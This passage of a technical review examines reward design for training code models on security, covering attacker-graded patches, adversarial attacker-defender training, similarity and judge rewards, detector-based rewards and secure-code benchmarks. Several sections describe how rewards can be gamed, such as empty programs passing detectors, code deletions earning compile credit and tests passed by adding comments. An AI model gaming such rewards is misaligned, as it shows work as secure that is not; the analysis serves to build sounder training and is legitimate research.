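The next table applies this to a model that writes correct patches half the time.

| Chance that the attacker finds a bypass (q) | Patches that survive | Surviving patches that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 90% | 55% | 91% |

If the attacker improves from 50% to 90%, the model's score falls from 75% to 55% even though its patches are no worse. To track progress, developers would need to keep using the same attacker or rescore old patches whenever they replace it. Repeating the search with the same attacker helps only with bypasses it missed by chance, not with those it is unable to find.

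P2Patch's own exploiter missed known routes in 22 of the system's 98 accepted patches. Those 22 passed the attacks, the regression checks and the human review, but each failed to block at least one fix-closed proof, and four blocked none. The other 76 blocked every fix-closed proof. For a flaw in the Java library hutool, the live proof led the patcher to repair one route, and the exploiter found no bypass. That patch blocked one of five fix-closed proofs, while the single-pass patch blocked four.

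The rate of successful bypasses also varied by model, from 31% of runs with GPT-5.6-luna to 47% with GLM 5.2. These rates don't show how the models rank as attackers, because each model attacked its own patches.

Neither an attacker nor a fuzzer can check whether a patch preserves the program's intended behaviour, so P2Patch leaves that to regression checks and reviewers. The reviewers rejected 26 of the 92 GPT-5.6-luna patches that had passed every automatic check, but only one of 99 from Claude Haiku 4.5. A training environment without reviewers would have rewarded the rejected patches too.

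### Training attackers and defenders together

A fixed attacker may become too easy to beat as the patching model improves. One answer is to train the attacker as well. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon Web Services, does this for code review. The attacker edits a real application to complete a development task and usually hides a known type of weakness in the change. The defender reads the change and judges whether it is safe.

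The attacker earns a reward only if its change builds, passes the tests, completes the task and contains a weakness that an existing exploit confirms. This reward increases as the defenders' confidence in the right answer falls. Some tasks instead require a harmless change, and the attacker gains when defenders raise a false alarm. The defender's reward depends on the result of execution, so neither side can succeed by persuading a model judge.

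The researchers trained four versions of each side. They compared the rewards of versions that had faced the same task and the same opponents, so that a hard task or a strong opponent would not make a good attempt look bad. A patch grader with a changing attacker would need the same precaution.

They tested the defender on four applications it had not seen in training. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on flawed and harmless changes. Guessing would score 50%.

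| Defender | Balanced accuracy on unseen applications |
|---|---:|
| Small model before training | 55.9% |
| After supervised training on security examples | 59.3% |
| Trained against a frozen attacker | 60.8% |
| Trained against a learning attacker | 64.8% |

Most of the gain over supervised training disappeared when the attacker stopped learning. *GPT-Red* (2026) studied malicious instructions to language models rather than code, and it also found that defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against frozen ones.

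The defender in Pahwa and colleagues' experiment would still be a poor grader, and it does not write patches. On the application used in training, it caught 84% of the flawed changes and falsely flagged 10% of the others. At those rates, if one change in a hundred contained a flaw, only 7.8% of its alarms would be correct.

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) did train a model to make repairs. The model alternates between putting a bug into a correct program and fixing it. As the fixer, it earns a reward when its repair passes the unit tests. As the bug generator, it earns a reward when the fixer's success rate over four attempts falls within a set range, and loses points if all four attempts succeed or all four fail.

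With these rewards alone, the generated bugs became difficult but unrealistic. The model got better at fixing model-written bugs, but its performance on human-made bugs improved early in training and then declined. The researchers corrected this by rewarding bugs that resembled a reference set of 900 and mixing reference bugs into the fixer's training. This raised the average repair rate by 7.0 percentage points over ordinary self-play. The experiment used ordinary programming errors and graded the repairs with unit tests, without attacking them.

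Neither experiment measures whether a trained model's security patches withstand attacks that the model did not face in training. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured this for a patching model trained together with an attacker. P2Patch has suitable tests but does no training, so it is unknown whether its gains would carry over to a trained model.

### What the attacker costs

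Running P2Patch eight times on each of its 101 flaws would cost about $1,700 at the reported average, compared with about $360 for the single-pass version. A training environment could save money by building the live proof once per flaw. It could also replay every bypass on all eight attempts, much as DARPA's organizers tested each patch against every team's proofs. All the attempts would then be tested against the same attacks, so a patch would be less likely to score well because its own attacker happened to miss a bypass.

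The larger drawback is that the developer needs an attacker that can break good patches. A model that refuses to write exploits can't do this, and in P2Patch a refusal ends the run. An existing model can do the job without further training, as one did in P2Patch. But the results from Pahwa and colleagues suggest that a defender may learn more from an attacker that keeps improving. In their experiment, the attacker's score for evading the original defenders rose from 0.19 to 0.37. The researchers limited the danger by having it hide known weaknesses in isolated copies of applications.

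A capable attacker can also produce exploits for software that people are using. Iranmanesh and colleagues found that nine of the gaps behind their residual proofs were still open in the current versions of eight projects. They reported the gaps to the developers and withheld 30 of the 66 residual proofs from publication. They had written the proofs by hand, but a training environment that attacked patches automatically could generate many similar ones. Its operators would have to keep these proofs secure and report the flaws.

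## Rewarding patches without running them

Tests and attackers can grade a patch only if the patched program runs. Most large collections of known vulnerabilities contain only the text of the code before and after the developers' fix. Researchers who train models on these collections therefore score a patch by how similar it is to that fix, or have another language model judge it.

### Why the data cannot be run

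BigVul and PrimeVul, two widely used collections, pair flawed C and C++ functions with their repaired versions. To run one of these functions, a grader needs the rest of the project at the right version, plus the libraries and compiler settings it used at the time. It also needs a proof of vulnerability and tests. *SeCuRepair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that vulnerability datasets lack builds and tests at the scale training requires. Few catalogued flaws have a public proof of vulnerability.

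Many cases drop out even when researchers have the original build system. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, collected 12,618 failed builds from an internal build system. They kept 6,190 after filtering and could confirm a minimal repair, by compiling it, for 4,105. These tasks had no tests, and the errors were compilation errors, which need no proof of vulnerability.

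### How SeCuRepair trains on text alone

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in two stages. They first had GPT-5 mini, a commercial model, write patches, but before each one it had to name the type of weakness, trace the cause and plan the repair. They discarded answers that were in the wrong format or whose patch differed too much from the developers' fix, then trained the small model to imitate the rest.

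The second stage used GRPO with eight attempts per flaw. Training began with fixes that edit one or two separate places in a function, then moved to fixes with three to five edits, and finally to fixes with more. The easier tasks stayed in the training set so that the model would not forget them. Yang and colleagues included fixes with two edits from the start because a model trained only on single edits learned to make overly local repairs.

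The reward is the average of four similarity scores between the model's patch and the developers' patch:

reward = (BLEU + syntax similarity + data-flow similarity + control-flow similarity) / 4

- BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many short sequences of tokens in the patch also occur in the reference.
- Syntax similarity is the share of the reference's syntax tree, divided into subtrees, that also appears in the patch.
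- Data-flow similarity is the share of the reference's links between variables that the patch reproduces.
- Control-flow similarity compares the two graphs of which statement can follow which.

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and a patch that does not parse earns 0. The syntax and data-flow scores divide by the size of the reference, so unnecessary code does not lower them.

The mixture is meant to tolerate differences in wording. For example, one TensorFlow function used a pointer without checking it. The developers added the condition `descr->fields == nullptr`, and SeCuRepair's model wrote `!descr->fields`. The conditions are equivalent and the surrounding code has the same structure, so the patch should still score well.

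### A close patch that fails and a distant one that works

The reward is less reliable when a correct patch has a different structure. Suppose the developers' fix for `get_value`, the function that reads one number from a list, is:

```c
    if (index >= 0 && index < len) return array[index];
    return -1;
```

One model writes almost the same code, but with `<=` in place of `<`:

```c
    if (index >= 0 && index <= len) return array[index];
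    return -1;
```

For a list of ten numbers, this version still accepts index 10 and reads past the end, so the original proof of vulnerability still works. Another model rejects the bad cases first:

```c
    if (index < 0) return -1;
    if (index >= len) return -1;
    return array[index];
```

This version behaves exactly like the developers' fix. The table lists BLEU scores for both, computed over sequences of up to four tokens, where every name, number and symbol is a token.

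| Sequence length | Wrong patch: sequences found in the reference | Correct patch: sequences found in the reference |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 token | 19 of 20 | 19 of 26 |
| 2 tokens | 17 of 19 | 15 of 25 |
| 3 tokens | 15 of 18 | 9 of 24 |
| 4 tokens | 13 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
| BLEU (geometric mean) | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The other three scores do not reverse this order. Changing `<` to `<=` does not affect the links between variables, the order of statements, or the shape of the syntax tree. If the wrong patch scores 1 on all three, its reward is 0.96. The correct patch would get at most 0.86 with three perfect scores, which its extra branch makes unlikely.

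Even a difference of 0.1 matters, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group. If four of eight attempts produce the wrong patch and four produce the correct one, each wrong patch gets an advantage of +1 and each correct patch gets −1. Training would then push the model toward the version that still has the flaw.

Replaying index 10 would reject the wrong patch immediately. A single proof of concept is a weak test for patches that treat only symptoms, but it catches some mistakes that barely lower a similarity score.

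### What SeCuRepair gained

Yang and colleagues compared their model with GPT-4o and with two earlier repair systems, VulMaster and FAVOR, which they retrained on the same data. No project appeared in both the training and test sets. They built a second test set from PrimeVul, with 1,554 pairs of functions from projects absent from the training data. Their main measure was CodeBLEU, which combines token matching with similarity of code structure and data flow.

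| System | CodeBLEU on BigVul | CodeBLEU on the PrimeVul test set |
|---|---:|---:|
| FAVOR | 25.78 | 11.77 |
| VulMaster | 26.33 | 11.62 |
| GPT-4o | 25.90 | 23.41 |
| SeCuRepair before reinforcement learning | 29.62 | 25.92 |
| SeCuRepair after reinforcement learning | 36.13 | 31.27 |

Reinforcement learning added 6.5 CodeBLEU points on BigVul and 5.4 on PrimeVul. But CodeBLEU measures largely the same things as the reward, so the gain shows that the model learned to write patches more like the developers' on unfamiliar projects, not how many more flaws those patches fix. Replacing a reward based only on BLEU with the full mixture also raised CodeBLEU by 7.67% in relative terms, which is unsurprising because the added parts of the reward are also parts of CodeBLEU.

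A high likeness score can even be a sign that the model memorized the patch. Shen and colleagues, who built PatchBench, used a similar score to detect this.

For a separate check, four people with experience in software security rated 309 patches from each of three systems. They did not know which system had written a patch, and rated how closely its meaning matched the developers' fix, from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues count a rating of 3 or more as a "workable draft", but a 3 can mean an incomplete fix or one with superfluous logic. The result depends heavily on where the line falls:

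| System | Rated 3 or more | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SeCuRepair | 58% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 16% | 6% |
| VulMaster | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Most of SeCuRepair's lead over GPT-4o comes from patches rated 3. Among patches rated 4 or above, meaning nearly or fully correct, SeCuRepair leads 55 to 50. Including patches rated 3 is reasonable if a developer will finish the model's patch, but the stricter count is more relevant if the model must remove flaws without help. Both counts rely on reading the patches rather than running them.

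There is better evidence that the training reduced SeCuRepair's reliance on one superficial feature, variable names. When the researchers replaced the name of one variable in each function with a random string, VulMaster's CodeBLEU fell by 14.75% and SeCuRepair's by 3.39%.

### Vul-R2 and the use of a model as judge

Earlier work relied more on textual similarity. SWE-RL, a training method for general software issues, scored a patch by comparing its text with the developers' version. SecRepair applied reinforcement learning to vulnerabilities, and Masud and colleagues place it among systems that rely mainly on similarity and other substitutes for running the code. According to *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025), SecRepair also needed the flaw's location as input.

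Wen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Vul-R2*, added a critic, a language model that decides whether a patch fixes the flaw. Their reward for the patch is:

- −2 if the critic rejects it
- 1 + similarity to the developers' fix if the critic accepts it

The similarity again runs from 0 to 1, and the model gains another point if it follows the answer format or loses one if it doesn't. A correct patch that looks different from the reference therefore always scores higher than a rejected one, provided that the critic judges both correctly. If the critic also accepts the `<=` version of `get_value`, the wrong patch scores higher because it is closer to the reference.

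Wen and colleagues first trained the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3, then applied reinforcement learning in two stages. In the easier first stage, the model picked the developers' fix from four options and wrote out the repaired code. The other three options came from the model's own failed attempts. In the harder second stage, it repaired the function without any options.

With ten candidate patches per flaw, the model exactly matched the developers' fix for 108 of 435 PrimeVul flaws, and the same base model after ordinary supervised training did so for 59. Wen and colleagues call these matches successful repairs. An exact match is right whenever the developers' fix is right, so this measure accepts few wrong patches. But it rejects every valid alternative, including the correct but distant version of `get_value`.

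Some of the matches may depend on knowledge of particular projects. PrimeVul separates training and test data by date, so the same project can appear in both. When Yang and colleagues separated BigVul by project instead, the exact-match rates of older systems fell by 88% to 90%, and every system they tested scored below 5%. Vul-R2 scored higher on SVEN, a collection it was not trained on, than on PrimeVul (39.1% against 24.8%), possibly because SVEN's flaws are easier or because the two collections overlap.

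The critic contributed little by this measure. Without it, the model matched 101 PrimeVul fixes instead of 108, and 143 SVEN fixes instead of 144. Wen and colleagues call the effect substantial and suggest that the critic recognizes valid patches that differ from the reference. Their results cannot test this explanation, because exact match counts all such patches as failures.

Other researchers doubt that models can judge security patches well enough. Yang and colleagues rejected a model judge because earlier research found that models often could not tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that, on the related task of triggering flaws, a model judge gave different verdicts on the same input across runs. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) nevertheless describes a reward from a teacher model, and its data includes repair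 tasks.

### What happens when the check is too weak

Li and colleagues tested what a model learns through GRPO from a check that is reliable but incomplete. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B repair C and C++ code that failed to compile. A patch that does not compile is certainly wrong, but a patch can compile because it deletes needed code or returns early. A security patch can stop a crash in the same ways without fixing the vulnerability.

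When patches only had to compile to receive the reward, the share that compiled rose quickly and then fell back. The share that also repaired the error properly stagnated or declined slightly. Li and colleagues then gave a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 0.5 if a strong model, Kimi-K2.5, judged the patch equivalent to a minimal version of the developers' repair. They later had Kimi-K2.5 score individual steps too, so that useful edits received more credit than rereading the same files.

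The full method raised the share of 400 test tasks where the patch compiled and passed the judge from 38.5% to 53.5%. In a controlled comparison, step scores raised the share from 48% to 53% and cut the average attempt from 23.5 steps to 17.0. The half-credit for compiling mattered much less at the end of training. A run without it reached 47.5% instead of 48.0%, or two fewer tasks, but both runs started from a model already trained with half-credit.

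Half-credit can also reinforce bad solutions. If four attempts fail to compile and four earn half-credit for compiling after deleting the faulty code, GRPO gives the deletions an advantage of +1. A patching reward that gave partial credit for stopping the crash would likewise reinforce superficial patches whenever no attempt fixed the cause.

The same judge supplied the reward and graded the test, so Li and colleagues had people check 400 of its verdicts. The checkers disagreed with 24 of its 200 acceptances and 16 of its 200 rejections. Eleven of the 24 wrongly accepted patches only suppressed the error message. The checkers agreed with 89% to 91% of the verdicts for models from four training runs, so the models had not obviously learned to exploit the judge's errors. After correcting for those errors, the researchers estimate that the step scores raised the true success rate from 45.5%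 to 51.7%.

This is encouraging for the use of model judges, but the task suits them because the judge saw a reference reduced to the necessary changes, with a median length of three lines. A security patch can be harder to compare with its reference because a valid fix may be in another function, and a small difference in a condition may leave the program open to attack.

Test machine failures also added noise. A good patch would score zero if its compilation ran out of memory. Li and colleagues therefore excluded from learning any attempts that ran out of memory or were cut short by repeated compilation timeouts. In preliminary runs, removing any one of their safeguards for faulty attempts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

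### Rewards from running the patch

The gains in security repair reported by SeCuRepair and Vul-R2 did not come from running patched programs, and Li and colleagues compiled their patches without testing them. Published training runs that reward vulnerability patches based on running them are hard to find, so it is unclear how much such a reward would improve a model on unseen vulnerabilities.

Execution-based training is more common for ordinary bugs. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a repair agent trained against one test that fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one. The agent can revise its patch up to five times. It receives a reward of 1.5 if the first version passes and 1.0 if a later version does. Training subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small difference in reward produces only a small difference in advantage.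 If the test machinery fails, the attempt's advantage is set to zero.

Likeness could supplement execution where both are available. When every attempt fails the tests, a likeness score would still rank the attempts, but perhaps wrongly, as it does for `get_value`. Masud and colleagues describe a safer method from code generation, in which a secondary score counts only after the program passes its tests. For patches, this would stop a wrong patch that fails the tests from outscoring a correct one. It would not help when every attempt fails, and among patches that pass, the likeness score would still favour those closest to the developers' wording.

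## SecCoderX and the reward for code with no detected flaw

When a model writes a new program instead of repairing an old one, the grader has no crashing input to replay and no official fix to compare with. The new code could contain any kind of flaw, or none. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents SecCoderX, a training system that rewards code in which a detector finds no flaw. A program that does nothing has no flaws either, so the reward also has to encourage useful code.

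### Tasks that invite a flaw

Collections such as PrimeVul do not record the requests that led developers to write the flawed functions. SecCoderX invents suitable requests in two steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a flawed function and describes five or ten software projects in which a developer might need similar code.
2. For each project, a language model writes a coding task in one of five programming languages. The task should be likely to lead to the same type of flaw, but it must not ask for unsafe code or hint at the weakness.

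For example, one C function that handles a directory setting had a flaw in how it followed links between files. One of the invented projects was a tool that builds software automatically. The resulting task asks for a Python function that creates a folder for build results and keeps it inside a given workspace. A solution that checks only the text of the path could still write outside the workspace if part of the path is a link.

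The method produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 types of weakness. None of them has tests.

### How good the detector is

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, as the detector because static analysers are slow, cover a limited range of flaws and often need code that compiles. They first trained it to imitate 37,000 analyses in which GPT-4.1 described the code, listed plausible weaknesses and checked for them one by one. They then used GRPO to reward correct verdicts. During SecCoderX's training, the detector also receives the type of weakness that the task was designed to provoke.

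On four test collections, the detector caught 81% of flawed code on average, and 59% of the code it flagged was actually flawed. Wu and colleagues combine these into an F1 score of 67.9, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3, and call the signal reliable. But a detector that flagged everything would score 66.7 on a collection where half the code is flawed.

The next table shows estimates of how often the detector flags safe code, assuming half of each collection is flawed. Youden's index is the share of flawed code the detector catches minus the share of safe code it flags.

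| Collection | Flawed code caught | Safe code flagged | Youden's index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PrimeVul | 81% | 80% | 0.01 |
| ProSec | 89% | 68% | 0.21 |
| SVEN | 84% | 61% | 0.23 |
| R2Vul | 71% | 27% | 0.44 |

On PrimeVul, the detector flags repaired code almost as often as flawed code. It does best on R2Vul, which also supplied the data for its reinforcement learning. ProSec uses synthesized code, so it is probably closest to the code the detector checks when it is used to train a code-writing model. A model can learn from a detector with an index of 0.21 if the detector's errors are random, but it could also learn to write in a style the detector tends to pass.

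### The reward formula

The detector's verdict is binary. Before training, the model writes one program for each task, which serves as the reference. Each new attempt then receives four scores:

- V, for security, is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one.
- L, for length, is 1 if the program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the reference. It is −0.5 if the program is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 outside those limits.
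- A, for likeness, runs from 0 to 1. It is the same kind of syntax similarity that SeCuRepair's reward uses, measured here against the reference. Names of variables and functions do not count.
- F, for format, is 1 if the code is in a marked code block.

They combine as follows:

reward = F + V + L + V × L × (1 + A)

The last term gives most of the credit to programs that both pass the detector and resemble the reference. Suppose the reference is a flawed 20-line program, and the detector accepts an empty code block because there is nothing to flag.

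| Attempt | V | L | A | Reward from F and V alone | Full reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Empty code block | 2 | −2 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| The flawed reference again, flagged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Secure program of 24 lines, accepted | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 7.6 |
| Secure program of 24 lines, wrongly flagged | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |

With only the format and security scores, the empty block would get 3 points, the same as a secure program that the detector doesn't flag. It would score higher on average, because the detector never flags it but often flags real code. At the 68% false-alarm rate estimated for ProSec, the secure program would average 1.6 points. Under the full formula, the secure program averages 3.8 and the empty block gets −3.

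The formula can also penalize good code. Suppose the reference has ten lines and a secure version needs 16, an increase of 60%. Its length score is −2, and the last term multiplies that penalty. With a likeness of 0.8, the accepted program scores −6.2, which is lower than the empty block's score and far below the 2 points for repeating the flawed program. The researchers expected most fixes to add only a few lines, but in a short function a few extra checks can exceed the limit.

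Length and likeness are also weak substitutes for tests. If the reference itself was wrong, the likeness score rewards keeping the mistake.

### What SecCoderX gained

Wu and colleagues trained three small code models with GRPO, using ten attempts per task. They compared the results with those of two earlier methods, SafeCoder, which trains a model to imitate curated secure code, and ProSec, which trains a model to prefer secure code over flawed code.

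The paper's main measure is the effective safety rate. Each program gets a functionality score from 0 to 1, which counts only if a checker finds the program safe. The rate is the average over all tasks, and the next table gives it as a percentage on two benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeLlama-7B | CyberSecEval | 21.0 | 9.6 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
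| CodeLlama-7B | CWEval | 19.0 | 13.6 | 15.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | CyberSecEval | 26.5 | 14.4 | 22.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | CWEval | 30.4 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CyberSecEval | 32.0 | 16.1 | 24.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CWEval | 32.9 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 34.3 |

SecCoderX raised the average score across both benchmarks by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points, a relative gain of about 10%. Both earlier methods lowered the average for every model because they damaged functionality. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ProSec on the largest model, since the researchers had to train that version themselves with data made for CodeLlama.

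Each benchmark used its own security checker rather than the detector that supplied the reward, so the gains are not simply a better score from that detector. CyberSecEval has the weaker checks. It uses a static analyser and has no functional tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the programs worked. CWEval runs both functional and security tests, and the gains there were smaller and less consistent. The share of safe programs fell slightly for CodeLlama and rose from 33.6% to 38.7% for the larger Qwen model, or about six more of the benchmark's 119 tasks.

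Training did no obvious harm to performance on ordinary programming problems. The larger Qwen model solved 82.7% of the HumanEval+ problems on the first attempt, up from 79.9%, and 67.5% of the MBPP+ problems, up from 65.0%. After SafeCoder training, it solved 62.1% and 54.2%, respectively.

The researchers also retrained this model with each part of the reward removed in turn. Removing the detector's score lowered safety by 6.0 points, almost the whole gain, so the detector appears to drive the improvement. Removing the likeness score lowered functionality by 5.6 points but raised the effective safety rate, which counts programs that both work and are safe, by 0.5 points.

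An untrained model twice the size, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, reached an average effective safety rate of 41.8%, compared with 35.8% for the trained 7B model. A slightly smaller share of its programs was safe, but more of its programs worked.

### SecureCodeRL and a security score that never changed

Functional tests are a more direct way to keep the code useful where they exist. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, combined them with the findings of Bandit, a static analyser for Python:

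reward = 0.6 × functional score + 0.4 × security score

The functional score gives partial credit because a small model rarely passes every test. A program earns 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. The security score starts at 1 and falls with each problem Bandit reports.

The evaluation used 20 programming-contest problems per model, and Bandit found no flaws in any of the programs. Every program therefore had a security score of 1, and the average total reward was 0.40 or 0.41 for every version of the model, almost all of it from the security term. The best version produced code that parsed for 60% of the problems and passed at least one test on only one problem. The researchers acknowledge that the result cannot show whether the model learned anything from the security score.

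Contest problems offer few opportunities for security flaws, because most solutions only read numbers and print an answer. In an earlier comparison of three larger models, Sijwali and Saha also found that the model worst at programming appeared safest. Only 20.2% of StarCoder2-7B's code parsed, but 99.7% of its output had no detected flaw. DeepSeek-6.7B passed the most tests and had the lowest share of output with no detected flaw, at 96.3%.

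### Why the signal fades

SecCoderX avoids SecureCodeRL's problem at first by using tasks that invite flaws, but a model that improves will make fewer of them. Under GRPO, a security score has no effect when every attempt in a group is clean. If each attempt has the same chance f of containing a flaw and the detector is perfect, the chance that ten attempts include both safe and flawed programs is

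1 − f^10 − (1 − f)^10

| Attempts that contain a flaw | Groups with a security signal |
|---:|---:|
| 30% | 97% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

An imperfect detector continues to produce differences, but a shrinking share of them reflects real flaws. If 1% of programs are flawed and the detector has the error rates estimated for ProSec, about 99% of its alarms are false. Further training would mostly teach the model to avoid whatever causes false alarms.

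In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) describe the same difficulty when training agents to defend simulated computer networks against an attacker that spreads from machine to machine. The defender can scan the network, restore a compromised machine or, in some experiments, place a decoy. A reward based on successful attacks gives the defender less to learn from as it gets better at preventing them.

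The researchers compared sparse rewards, which score only a few situations, with dense rewards, which score nearly every step. They trained 25 agents for each setting and measured the highest number of machines compromised during each step. This count includes machines that the defender restored before the step ended, which the usual scores miss. The table covers two simulators, Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over networks of 2 to 50 machines, with decoys available, while MiniCAGE has a single network of 13 machines.

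| Reward | Type | Machines compromised, Yawning Titan | Machines compromised, MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| +1 when no machine is compromised | Sparse | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| +1 when none is compromised, −1 for the worst outcome | Sparse | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| −1 for the worst outcome | Sparse | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | Dense | 6.29 | not tested |
| Penalties for compromises and costly actions | Dense | 6.21 | 1.41 |

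The worst outcome in Yawning Titan was the loss of every machine, and in MiniCAGE it was disruption of the main operational server. Penalizing only this outcome produced the weakest defenders, while rewarding a fully secure network produced the best. The fading signal is probably only part of the reason. In Yawning Titan, an agent that saves one machine out of 50 never receives the penalty, so it has no incentive to protect the other 49.

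The advantage over dense rewards was large in Yawning Titan but small in MiniCAGE, where it did not extend to the worst cases. In the worst 5% of runs, agents with the +1 reward had an average of 3.11 compromised machines, compared with 2.02 for the standard dense reward. The attacker also disrupted the main server more often, 0.28 times per run compared with 0.03, but gained full control of far fewer important machines.

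A reward for complete success works here partly because each run starts with an uncompromised network, so the agent receives the reward from the beginning and learns to keep it. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) recommend sparse rewards for the same reason, based on a workshop with 25 specialists. A model that writes code starts with an empty file and may never produce a program that is both correct and secure. Bates and colleagues do not claim that sparse rewards are better in every field.

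Developers can keep the reward useful for training a code-writing model by replacing tasks it has mastered with tasks on which it still makes mistakes. SecCoderX's tasks come from flaws that human developers made, and the set does not change as the model improves. An attacker that learns alongside the defender, as in Pahwa and colleagues' experiment, would keep supplying new tasks.

### Testing new programs with exploits

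A stronger measure of secure coding is to run each program against functional tests and real attacks. In BaxBench, a widely used benchmark of this kind, a model writes the server side of a web application. The benchmark sends requests to the running application to test its functions, then runs expert-written exploits, as *MACGen* (2026) describes. A program succeeds only if it passes the functional tests and every exploit fails.

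Models trained for secure coding still do poorly on BaxBench. *SecPI* (2026) reports only modest improvements from such training, with low scores for every version. It attributes these results to the training tasks, which were short, self-contained problems instead of whole applications. SecCoderX's tasks have a similar limit, at most 300 lines of code.

Expert-written exploits can also miss flaws. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used language models to write new security tests for BaxBench's 28 scenarios, and these were stricter than the experts' tests. On 40 new scenarios made the same way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the functional tests 82.7% of the time, but many of its working programs were open to attack.

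*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the SecCoderX paper, reports the most recent results. The benchmark, LSCBench, takes 150 vulnerabilities from real projects and removes the code that contained them. An agent must write the missing code from a description that never mentions security. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then check the functions and replay attacks against the running program.

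Six models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but they wrote code that was both working and secure on only 16.4% (Kimi K3) to 25.1% (Claude Fable 5). The researchers reran the other four models with one added sentence asking for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure, with the reminder |
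|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so many of the flaws in its code did not come from a lack of knowledge. Training might make the model write code this carefully without a reminder. With the reminder, the model still failed more than half of the tasks, which suggests that missing knowledge is also a cause.

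In one task, Kimi K3 wrote a program that worked but was open to attack. The task was to write a Java component that imports settings from uploaded archives. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the code read the settings with a library's default loader, which lets a malicious file create arbitrary Java objects, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed both sets of tests.

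The models did best on flaws that a local check can prevent. On average, 34.3% of their programs worked and were secure when the risk was a memory error, such as the out-of-bounds read in `get_value`. This fell to 0.7% when the program had to withhold private data and 2.4% when it had to refuse to contact certain network addresses. The last two defences depend on how people will use the program, and the task descriptions did not state which data or addresses to protect. Some of the failures may therefore reflect missing requirements as well as careless code. A detector that reads only the code would lack the same information.

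LSCBench's developers also found that many of the tests they started from searched the source code for certain text, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comments. Five security experts rewrote those tests to attack the running program. To check the new tests, the researchers pasted the text of each official fix into the flawed program as comments and required the program to still fail.

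An empty program withstands every attack here too, so a training reward would also have to require that the code pass the functional tests. The median scenario would still have only five security tests, which leaves many attacks untried, whereas a checked proof can cover every input. The developers also chose the hardest cases from their sources, so a model's failure rate on everyday code is probably lower. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), an unmodified model produced working applications for 26 of 28 BaxBench scenarios, and 17 of those also withstood every exploit.

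## Dafny and the reward for code with a checked proof

Secure-by-construction code relies on the programming language or a machine-checked proof to rule out a class of flaws for every input. The Rust compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, goes further by accepting a function only if it can prove that the function does what the programmer specified. For training, either tool gives a more certain result than SecCoderX's detector.

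### How Dafny checks a program

This Dafny method returns the largest number in an array:

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
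  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition that every caller must meet, in this case that the array is not empty. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which means the result must satisfy it. Here, no number in the array can be larger than `m`. Each `invariant` must hold before the loop starts and after every iteration.

Dafny turns the program into proof obligations, logical statements that must all be true, and passes them to an automatic solver. For `Largest`, the solver has to prove four things:

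1. Every access falls inside the array. Position 0 exists because of the precondition, and position `i` exists because the loop runs only while `i` is below the length.
2. Both invariants hold at the start, and each round preserves them.
3. The loop ends.
4. The postcondition holds afterwards. At that point `i` equals the length, so the second invariant covers the whole array.

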